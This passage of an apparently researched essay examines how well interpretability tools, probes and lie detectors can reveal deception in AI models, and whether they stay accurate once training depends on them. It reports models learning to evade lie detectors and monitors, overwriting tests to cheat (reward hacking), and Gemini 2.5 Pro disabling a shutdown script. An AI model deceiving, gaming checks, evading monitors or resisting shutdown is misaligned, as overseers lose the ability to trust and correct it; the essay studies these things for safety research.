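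This is a large improvement. But methods tend to explain the common and simple parts of a model first, and a mechanism for betraying people in rare circumstances may be neither. If it has an 80% chance of being in the unexplained tenth, the same clean result leaves a chance of

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

and the audit has achieved very little. The tools explained 90% of the model in both cases, so that percentage alone doesn't tell anyone how reassuring a clean result is.

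### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in superintelligent systems. He used to believe the opposite, for the usual reason that a deceptive model can fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. He came to think that people were applying a double standard, because they saw the deep flaws in testing behaviour but assumed that interpretability had none as deep.

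One flaw Nanda lists in interpretability is the difficulty of proving a negative. He asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could say that it contains no deception, and thinks the certainty required is far beyond present methods. The tools also make errors, and nobody has a true account of a model's workings to compare their output with. He adds that models seem to have some clean structure and a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't sure.

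He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect behavioural tests to reach that standard either. He is less confident about what might happen if AI systems did the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before anyone built a superintelligence.

He still expects interpretability to be useful as one layer of defence among several, in ways that don't require showing that a mechanism is absent. Probes take little enough compute to run on everything a model does, and can flag suspicious cases for a slower, more accurate check. Steering might make a model act as it would outside a test, which would make behavioural tests more informative. When a model does something strange, such as adding a security hole to important code, researchers can use interpretability to find possible explanations, then verify them in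 other ways.

Layers help most when they fail on different cases. If two checks each miss 20% of deceptive models and their failures are independent, together they miss 4%. Getting below 0.1% would take five such checks. But adding layers does little if a deceptive model that passes one check usually passes the others, and a model trying to look safe might well pass several. Nanda's argument therefore supports using imperfect tools but doesn't show that combining enough of them will produce a reliable one.

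### What the common measures leave out

The simplest measure of completeness is reconstruction error. If the true activations are x and the explanation predicts x̂, the relative error is

‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

For x = (3, 4) and x̂ = (3, 3), the squared error is 1/25, or 4%, of the squared length of x. The measure's weakness is that it treats all errors of the same size alike. The missing 4% might be noise, or it might be the only sign that the model has recognised a test.

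Researchers can instead put the reconstruction back into the model and see how well the model still works. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, on average. Let L be the normal loss, L₀ the loss when researchers delete the activations altogether, and L′ the loss when they substitute the reconstruction. Then

loss recovered = (L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

With L = 2.00, L₀ = 10.00 and L′ = 2.16, the reconstruction recovers 98% of the loss. It seems nearly complete mostly because deleting the activations raises the loss so much that almost any substitute does better.

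Training compute gives a more honest comparison. Loss falls very slowly as developers spend more on training. An early estimate was that it is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation. On that estimate, a model with a loss of 2.16 instead of 2.00 is as good as one trained with

(2.00 / 2.16)²⁰ ≈ 0.21

of the compute. The explanation that recovered 98% of the loss has thrown away the benefit of nearly four fifths of the training. If part of the loss is unavoidable, as later estimates assume, the true cost is higher still.

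The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq made an estimate of this kind in 2024. When OpenAI inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 that same year, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Those figures are dated, but converting the loss into equivalent training compute is still worth doing for any new method, because much of the difference between a strong model and a weak one can be in the last few per cent of the loss. The abilities that make a model dangerous are probably part of that difference.

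Even a perfect score would not rule out an unexplained rare mechanism, because loss is an average. If a mechanism acts on one word in a billion and changes the loss there by 10, leaving it out of the explanation changes the average by 0.00000001, which is too small a change to notice.

Ablation tests a particular explanation more directly. Researchers switch off everything outside the circuit they identified to see whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Then they switch off the circuit and leave the rest on to see whether the circuit is necessary. The result depends on how they switch parts off. Setting a part to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, so many researchers use the part's average value instead.

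Causal scrubbing is stricter. Suppose the explanation is that one neuron records whether a piece of text in a program opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and that another neuron is irrelevant to how the text closes. If this is right, two substitutions should do no harm:

1. Researchers can replace the first neuron's value with its value from any other program in which the text opened with the same kind of mark.
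2. They can replace the second neuron's value with its value from any program at all.

An average contains no information about any particular input, so freezing the second neuron at its average removes its contribution without adding misleading information. Causal scrubbing instead gives the neuron its value from a random program. That value might push the model toward the wrong answer, so if the model does use the neuron, causal scrubbing is more likely to reveal it.

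### Training models that are easier to explain

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the model instead of the interpretability method. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron could interact with only a few other parts of the model. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

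They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every small component an on-off switch and trained the switches to leave on as few components as possible while the model still did the task well. They held each switched-off component at its average value over the training text. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with the same loss.

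The circuit for one task, closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the text closes.

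A different circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes when a very long list diluted the average or a stray open bracket in an earlier comment raised it. Both kinds of input caused mistakes in the complete model, and the long list also caused them in dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because the researchers hadn't used those inputs to find the circuit.

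The circuits also passed both ablation tests. Switching off everything outside the circuit left performance on the task intact, and switching off the circuit ruined it. But they did not pass causal scrubbing. Even the second substitution alone, which uses values from random text instead of averages, was a much harder test. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in such circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing.

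Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because today's chips are built for dense arithmetic. The researchers also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way.

Researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest building a sparse counterpart for only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. That might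 be practical, but somebody would first have to choose examples of deception, and the model's own deception might not resemble them.

### What the surviving weights do

A circuit explains one task that a researcher chose. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. To show that something is absent from a model, a researcher would also have to account for the other 32 connections and every component that appears in no known circuit.

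Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attempted this larger task in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They picked nonzero weights at random, set each to zero, and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when each weight matters, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*". The researchers kept the best rule for each weight.

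To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. If the loss is L normally, L₀ without the weight, and L_rule with the weight restored where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L) / (L₀ − L)

They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss only to 2.009, the recovery is 10%, and the rule has captured most of the weight's effect. A weight passed if recovery was at least 75% where the rule applied and at most 25% elsewhere, and the rule applied to no more than half the text. The last condition excludes rules that succeed by applying nearly everywhere.

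| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a workshop abstract on the work, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test cut the best model's figure by more than half and nearly eliminated the dense models' apparent successes. Anyone reading a claim about how much of a model is interpretable should check which of these tests it passed.

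The choice of which weights to count matters even more. About 99% of the weights in the Python model are zero and need no explanation. If these are counted as explained, roughly 99.15% of the model's weights have an explanation, even though 85% of the nonzero weights have none.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound, since a simple rule about nearby words can't express an idea such as "this passage is about a person". Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it then does. For weights whose removal changes the loss by less than about a millionth, the measurement is mostly noise, and a mechanism that acts only in very rare circumstances would look exactly like one of these weights.

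### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Another way to measure understanding is to ask for a proof. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a minimum for a model's accuracy, and they measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A shorter proof has to use facts about how the model works. These models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Someone who knows this can check the attention and the copying separately and combine the results, so the number of cases grows with 64³, about 262,000, instead of 64⁴.

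A shorter proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy, because it must allow for the worst case in everything it doesn't check. If the explanation behind the proof is wrong or leaves out something important, the guarantee drops further. A good guarantee from a short proof is therefore a sign of understanding. In a study of 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to need more knowledge of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

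This measure is hard to cheat, since a persuasive but false story about the model doesn't shorten a valid proof. It is also very demanding. An explanation might ignore 100 small terms, each of which could shift the answer by 0.01 in either direction. If the terms vary independently, they will typically shift the answer by about 0.1 in total. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting it the same way, for a total of 1.0, which may make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of such errors as a main obstacle, and it is one reason the Alignment Research Center accepts heuristic explanations in place of proofs.

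A guarantee about average accuracy would not rule out deception. A proof that a model gets 99.9% of the lists right still allows nearly 17,000 wrong answers, and one might be enough for a deceptive model. The proof would have to cover every input, and somebody would have to define deception precisely enough to prove something about it.

### Goodfire's claim that neurons are already legible

All these measures look less discouraging if most of a model is easy to read. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, made that case in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field gave up on single neurons too soon. The evidence for superposition included neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped find some of that evidence and now thinks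 he misread it.

He proposes instead that a neuron's new uses grow out of its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it was an arbitrary mixture. He also retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, using the same data and the same number of neurons. The share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

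A neuron can represent one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "neuron pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. An automated project he started in 2023, on an older model, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

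The 90% comes from what he calls preliminary audits, and he says it changes with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what one regards as a single job. He prefers that readers treat it as a rough indication rather than a precise score. The essay is therefore weak evidence for the number, though the retrained image model is a striking result.

A technical companion from November describes a fuller set of measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations they were studying, set the others to zero, and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. They traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its activity into roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote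 a description of each neuron and tested it:

- Given the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

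The last test is the most impressive, because a description has to work on text nobody had collected. The first is easier than it sounds, since random text will rarely resemble what a neuron for, say, Colorado responds to. By the earlier compute estimate, a 2.9% rise in loss is like training with 56% of the compute, so the weak activations may matter more than "only 2.9%" suggests. The descriptions also fit these activations least well.

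Outside work supports part of the claim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a model's activity with few active units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In its example, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

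A test on 23 open models was less favourable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 97% of those 286,000 were perfectly clear, more than 8,000 would still be unexplained at every step. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly but had not published the result by the end of November.

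Goodfire's business is explaining AI models, so it benefits if people believe this is possible. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, held several conversations with the company, which Anthropic has backed. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, which anyone with enough computing power can attempt because the Qwen models are open.

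The objection most relevant to deception is about the text Goodfire used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to explain and predict what models do in unfamiliar situations. A description based on ordinary text may be accurate only for ordinary text. The post proposes trying nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange strings that make models misbehave, and invented patterns that a model has to work out on the spot. It also suggests a good minimum standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

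Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role related to tornadoes. That role is not a concern, but a rare role that matters would look much the same, and researchers would find it only if their text happened to trigger it.

Several researchers were unimpressed by the essay, according to newsroomamerica.com (2026), which summarised MIT Technology Review's coverage. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%. Nanda called the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% conflict less than they seem to, because someone could understand every neuron in a model without understanding what the neurons do together. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

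### Gao and Nanda on full understanding

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had changed its strategy to reflect his doubts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, measuring its progress by experiment. Sparse autoencoders' disappointing results on practical tasks had already weakened the case for the older approach.

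Leo Gao, first author on the weight-sparse work, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printed value gives a little information and may mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that an alignment technique could stop working at any time if nobody knows why it works, and that people who do know have a better chance of noticing when a new kind of model is about to break it.

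Gao argues that the ambitious aim of fully understanding a model is specific enough to guide research. Researchers can replace activations with values simulated from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to their circuits, and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker ones and make them stricter over time. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models they trained to be interpretable. He hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1 that would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefits justify the attempt.

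A commenter on the essay asked what "full understanding" means. If it means that one person can hold the whole explanation in mind, it is unattainable, because the world is very detailed and models learn much of that detail. If it means that a person could answer any particular question given enough time, that person must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires examining the whole model. If good but inconclusive arguments are enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious. Such arguments are also hard to make in practice, because when researchers switch off one part of a model, another part sometimes takes over its job, making the first part look less important than it was.

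The same commenter likes most of the research Gao favours and expects it to hold up better than the alternatives as models change. Nanda also wants interpretability research to continue alongside other approaches. Both disagree with Gao mainly about whether the long tail of a model's odd habits will ever become small enough for people to understand. The weight-sparse results are mildly encouraging for very small models, but the follow-up suggests that most of the tail is still unexplained even in those.

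How much of a model must be explained depends on what the explanation is for. Explaining one mechanism is enough for a warning, provided that removing the mechanism changes the behaviour. For a monitor, developers can leave most of the model unexplained, but they need a measured error rate on cases like those it will be used on.

To support a claim that a model lacks some mechanism, the best option may be to delete everything the explanation doesn't cover and run only what is left. If the explanation is faithful, this removes any mechanism hidden in the unexplained part. The resulting drop in performance can be converted to compute. In the earlier example, where the explanation recovered 98% of the loss, the remaining model would be as good as one trained on about a fifth of the compute. Developers would still have to check what the explained parts can do in combination, and few companies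 would accept such a drop in performance while their competitors did not. But a judge would learn far more from this compute figure than from the percentage of neurons with a label.

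## Asking whether readings stay true once training depends on them

A reading is whatever an interpretability method reports about a model, such as a probe's score for dishonesty. Inventors usually check their methods on models that weren't trained to produce good readings. If developers then reward a model for good readings, the readings may stop being accurate. Hubinger's ladder has separate rungs for tools whose readings stay accurate under this kind of training.

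### Three ways to use a reading

Suppose a laboratory has a probe that scores how dishonest a model's answers are, and an auditor uses it on a finished model. Nothing in that model's development favoured low scores, so the probe should be about as accurate as it was in its inventors' tests, provided the model resembles the ones they used.

The laboratory can also train eight models and keep the one with the lowest probe score. Choosing this way favours honest models, but also dishonest ones that the probe happens to miss. The selection pressure is weak, because picking one model out of eight amounts to three yes-or-no decisions, and the laboratory hasn't used the probe to change any of the models.

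If the laboratory instead includes the probe's score in the training reward, thousands of small weight updates each favour whatever lowers that score. Training can therefore create new ways of passing the probe, beyond those the laboratory could find by choosing among existing models.

In practice the uses overlap. A team that keeps adjusting its training recipe until the probe's score falls is using the probe to select models, even if it says it only uses the probe to learn about them. Researchers put similar pressure on their own metrics when they tune a method to score well on them.

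### How much a pass is worth

Take some made-up figures. Of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned. A test misses 20% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so 20 misaligned models and 855 good ones pass. The misaligned share of the models that pass is

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

which is much better than the original 10%. Now suppose that pressure from training raises the miss rate to 90% and changes nothing else. The share becomes

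90 / (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%

and the test has told the developers almost nothing. They would probably think things had improved, because 94.5% of their models now pass, up from 87.5%.

MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, considers a case in which only 10% of models are aligned. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard each model that fails and train another using a new idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they train on the test instead, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%, because the example assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to one that passes.

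He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. They had no reason to prepare, so the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first person to see it looks up the translation.

Screening has limits too. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so developers would need an average of five to six full training runs to get one that does. If 1% of models are aligned and the test passes them only twice as often as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that none of them work, screening can't find an aligned model.

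A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, puts the disagreement in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on a test tends to push the test's likelihood ratio towards 1, but it may also improve the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. In MacDermott's example, those odds are 1 to 9, and screening multiplies them by 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test made 60% of models aligned, the developers would do better even if the test became useless, and they would need only one training run.

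I think the reply is correct, but the developers still can't learn from the ruined test whether 60% of their models are aligned or 10%, since nearly all of them pass in either case. To find out, they need evidence they haven't used in training.

### Training with honesty detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector helps train a model. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that the facts contradict. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

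A simple probe, trained on 5% of the examples, labeled the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. This scoring represents ordinary raters who prefer the lie unless the probe flags it for a more careful reviewer.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries out its own answers (GRPO) | 95% | 8% |
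| Model tries out its own answers (GRPO) | 57% | 93% |
| Model learns from fixed pairs of answers (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

An undetected lie earned the model 2 points, a detected lie lost it 1, and telling the truth earned it 1. Against the detector that caught 57% of lies, a model that lied at random would average 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points per lie, so it would do better to tell the truth. The trained model lied almost every time and nearly all its lies went undetected, so models can learn to defeat internal monitors when training rewards them for it.

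With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. A model trained with DPO never tries out its own answers during training, so it gets much less feedback about which lies succeed.

The third influence was a penalty for changing too much. GRPO maximises

J = R − βD

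where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 led to roughly 90% undetected lies, and raising β brought lying down towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. The penalty helps because the reference model is mostly honest. If developers began with a deceptive model, the same penalty would help to keep it deceptive.

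Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training on fixed answers, applying a strong penalty, and keeping a separate monitor that is not used in training. They used only one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Detectors work better on larger models, but larger models may also learn from fewer successful lies. Developers of frontier models also tend to use weaker penalties.

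An experiment on false claims went better. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used probes to reward a 12-billion-parameter model for withdrawing or correcting its mistakes. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so training couldn't alter the network they were reading. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those 58 points came from training alone. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims afterwards, and the other 13 came from the mistakes those corrections fixed.

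The reward probes ranked corrections as well as before when Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model. The model also made as many factual claims per answer as before, about 63, so it hadn't improved its score by saying less. The researchers caution that longer training might change the result.

The two experiments differ in what the rest of the reward favoured. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, whereas nothing in the Goodfire reward favoured a false claim. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on whether to train on a model's written reasoning, cites a similar finding by Kaufmann and colleagues that the reasoning became less useful to monitors when the reward for it conflicted with the reward for the final answer. Their framework predicts no such loss when the two rewards don't conflict.

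A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once training depends on it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a small model programming problems on which it could cheat by overwriting the tests. During training, they penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged cheating. Some monitors were real, and others were artificial ones that gave the true answer except for errors inserted at random. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had started out at least as accurate. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors usually have a pattern that a model can learn.

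Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but led to more evasion. Including easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples of this cheat. The probe suppressed the cheating even in new runs, but its readings became less reliable there, so better behaviour doesn't prove that a reading is still sound.

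### Whether deeper understanding would hold up better

A probe detects a sign that usually accompanies lying, but the sign may stop accompanying it during training. An explanation of the mechanism that produces the lies should be harder to separate from them. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* expects deep understanding to be more useful partly for this reason, and partly because people who know what went wrong can fix the cause.

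Understanding a model more deeply may also make failures easier to notice, as Gao argues. A probe returns a number no matter how the model has changed. But if researchers can explain a mechanism, they can predict, for example, what the model will do when they switch off a component. If training changes the mechanism, some of those predictions should fail.

Yudkowsky warns that, in this kind of training, "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees for language models, except where tools are so thorough that they would detect any bad thought. Byrnes calls that a long shot, and the many unexplained weights in even the small sparse models support his doubt. A problem could develop in the unexplained part during training while every prediction about the rest stayed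 correct.

Speed is another difficulty. Gao's team can often understand one of its simplified circuits in about a day, but training needs a reading for every batch of answers. Developers would probably train on a fast approximation of the deep explanation, and training would then put pressure on that shallow signal.

There is little direct evidence on whether readings stay true once training depends on them. In the programming experiment, more capable AI judges lost less accuracy during training, but reasoning before the verdict helped one judge and hurt another. These judges read only the model's answers, so the results are weak evidence about explanations of its internals.

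*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues that using internals in training does not require complete understanding of them. Training tends to find the easiest route to a high reward. A reading has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only such route. But if honest work earns nearly as much reward, defeating the reading only has to be harder than being honest, so a fairly shallow signal might be enough, as it seems to have been in Goodfire's experiment.

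Byrnes suggests a different design modeled on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain seems to base some of its rewards on beliefs. In his account, those rewards change what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs. Training a system built this way would put less pressure on the accuracy of the readings, though he has since pointed out that some pressure would remain. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires like this, and nobody knows how to make a competitive model that does.

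### What a proposal can offer

A method's inventors can name a reading that developers will not train on. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argued that internals deserve special treatment because developers who train on them have nothing left to check. Those who train on a model's answers can still check its reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still check its internals. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and one may fail while others keep working. He would rather train against a fixed probe and then fit a new one to the finished model than keep refitting the probe during training, because he expects refitting to make the model harder to probe. He considers these views guesses that researchers should test.

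Keeping a reading out of training requires care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that it had mistakenly put training pressure on Claude's written reasoning more than once. The same could happen to a probe held back from training, so a proposal should explain how developers would find out.

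Using several readings helps most when they make different mistakes, which is hard to judge from their names. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier detectors of lies and deception. All were linear probes that differed mainly in their training data, so they might well fail in the same cases. Researchers could check this by training a model against one detector, then measuring how much worse the others become at catching the bad behaviour that remains.

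Using a reading to find the cause of a fault is often better than training against the reading. If a monitor flags a hundred cases of cheating on programming tasks, people can look at them, discover that the model can edit the tests, and remove that ability. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* recommends this over training directly against fragile signals. The repair works even for cases the monitor would have missed. This approach helps less with deceptive alignment, where the training tasks may have no single flaw to repair. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says developers should probably just not deploy a model caught scheming.

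Developers need to measure the miss rate again after training, whatever safeguards they use. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means little without knowing how many faults the test can detect, and proposes planting known faults in models and counting how many the test finds. If a test found 80 of 100 planted faults before training depended on it and 10 afterwards, developers would know to stop trusting a pass. Finding 80 again would be encouraging, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that training produces on its own.

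## Designing small experiments that say something about later models

A proxy task is a small, measurable experiment on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can measure yet. One example is planting faults in a model and counting how many a test finds. The goal is usually for a method to work on models far more capable than any that exist, so researchers can only measure proxies today, and some are much better than others.

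Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made proxy tasks central to its new strategy in December 2025. Researchers first name the real goal, which they call a North Star, such as telling whether a misbehaving model intends harm. They then choose a proxy task on current models and ask whether success would convince them they were closer to that goal. If it wouldn't, they choose another. They try the simplest methods first, such as questioning the model or reading its written reasoning, and compare more elaborate methods with those.

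A test of understanding also qualifies if it could fail. For example, OpenAI's researchers predicted that a very long list would mislead the bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model, then tested that prediction. For open-ended exploration, Nanda's team sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which the researchers should show that their discovery helps with some task. Critics think such limits discourage the most important discoveries.

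In one investigation, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. When the researchers read the model's reasoning to see whether this was self-preservation, they found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. Once they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

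Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because Gemini had written it down. A method for the core problems has to work on models that don't write down their reasoning, so it could still be useful even if a simple method performs better today. But its developers then need to test it on a task where the simple method fails for the same reason it would fail on later models, such as finding a goal in a model that has learned not to admit to having it.

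### What researchers measured in sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into a short list of understandable features and so make many other interpretability problems easier. Researchers mostly judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed the activations, or how well they preserved the model's performance, with a given number of active features. Scores improved, and the method still worked on frontier models, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The team later concluded that it had learned little in the first six months about whether its hope was realistic.

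The team learned more from a prediction that failed. An ordinary probe may rely on accidental regularities in its training examples. A probe built from a few readable features should be less prone to this and so work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen knowledge. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it would have struggled to make that decision confidently from the older scores.

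The method did prove good at finding things nobody had known to look for, such as the features that mark a name as known or unknown and the rhyming words that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented before it began a line. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team thinks collecting labelled examples of it works better.

An experiment with artificial data helps to explain why accurate reconstruction was a poor proxy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations by adding together about 20 of 3,200 made-up features at a time, then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three had found only 7–9% of the features, and the best had found 43%.

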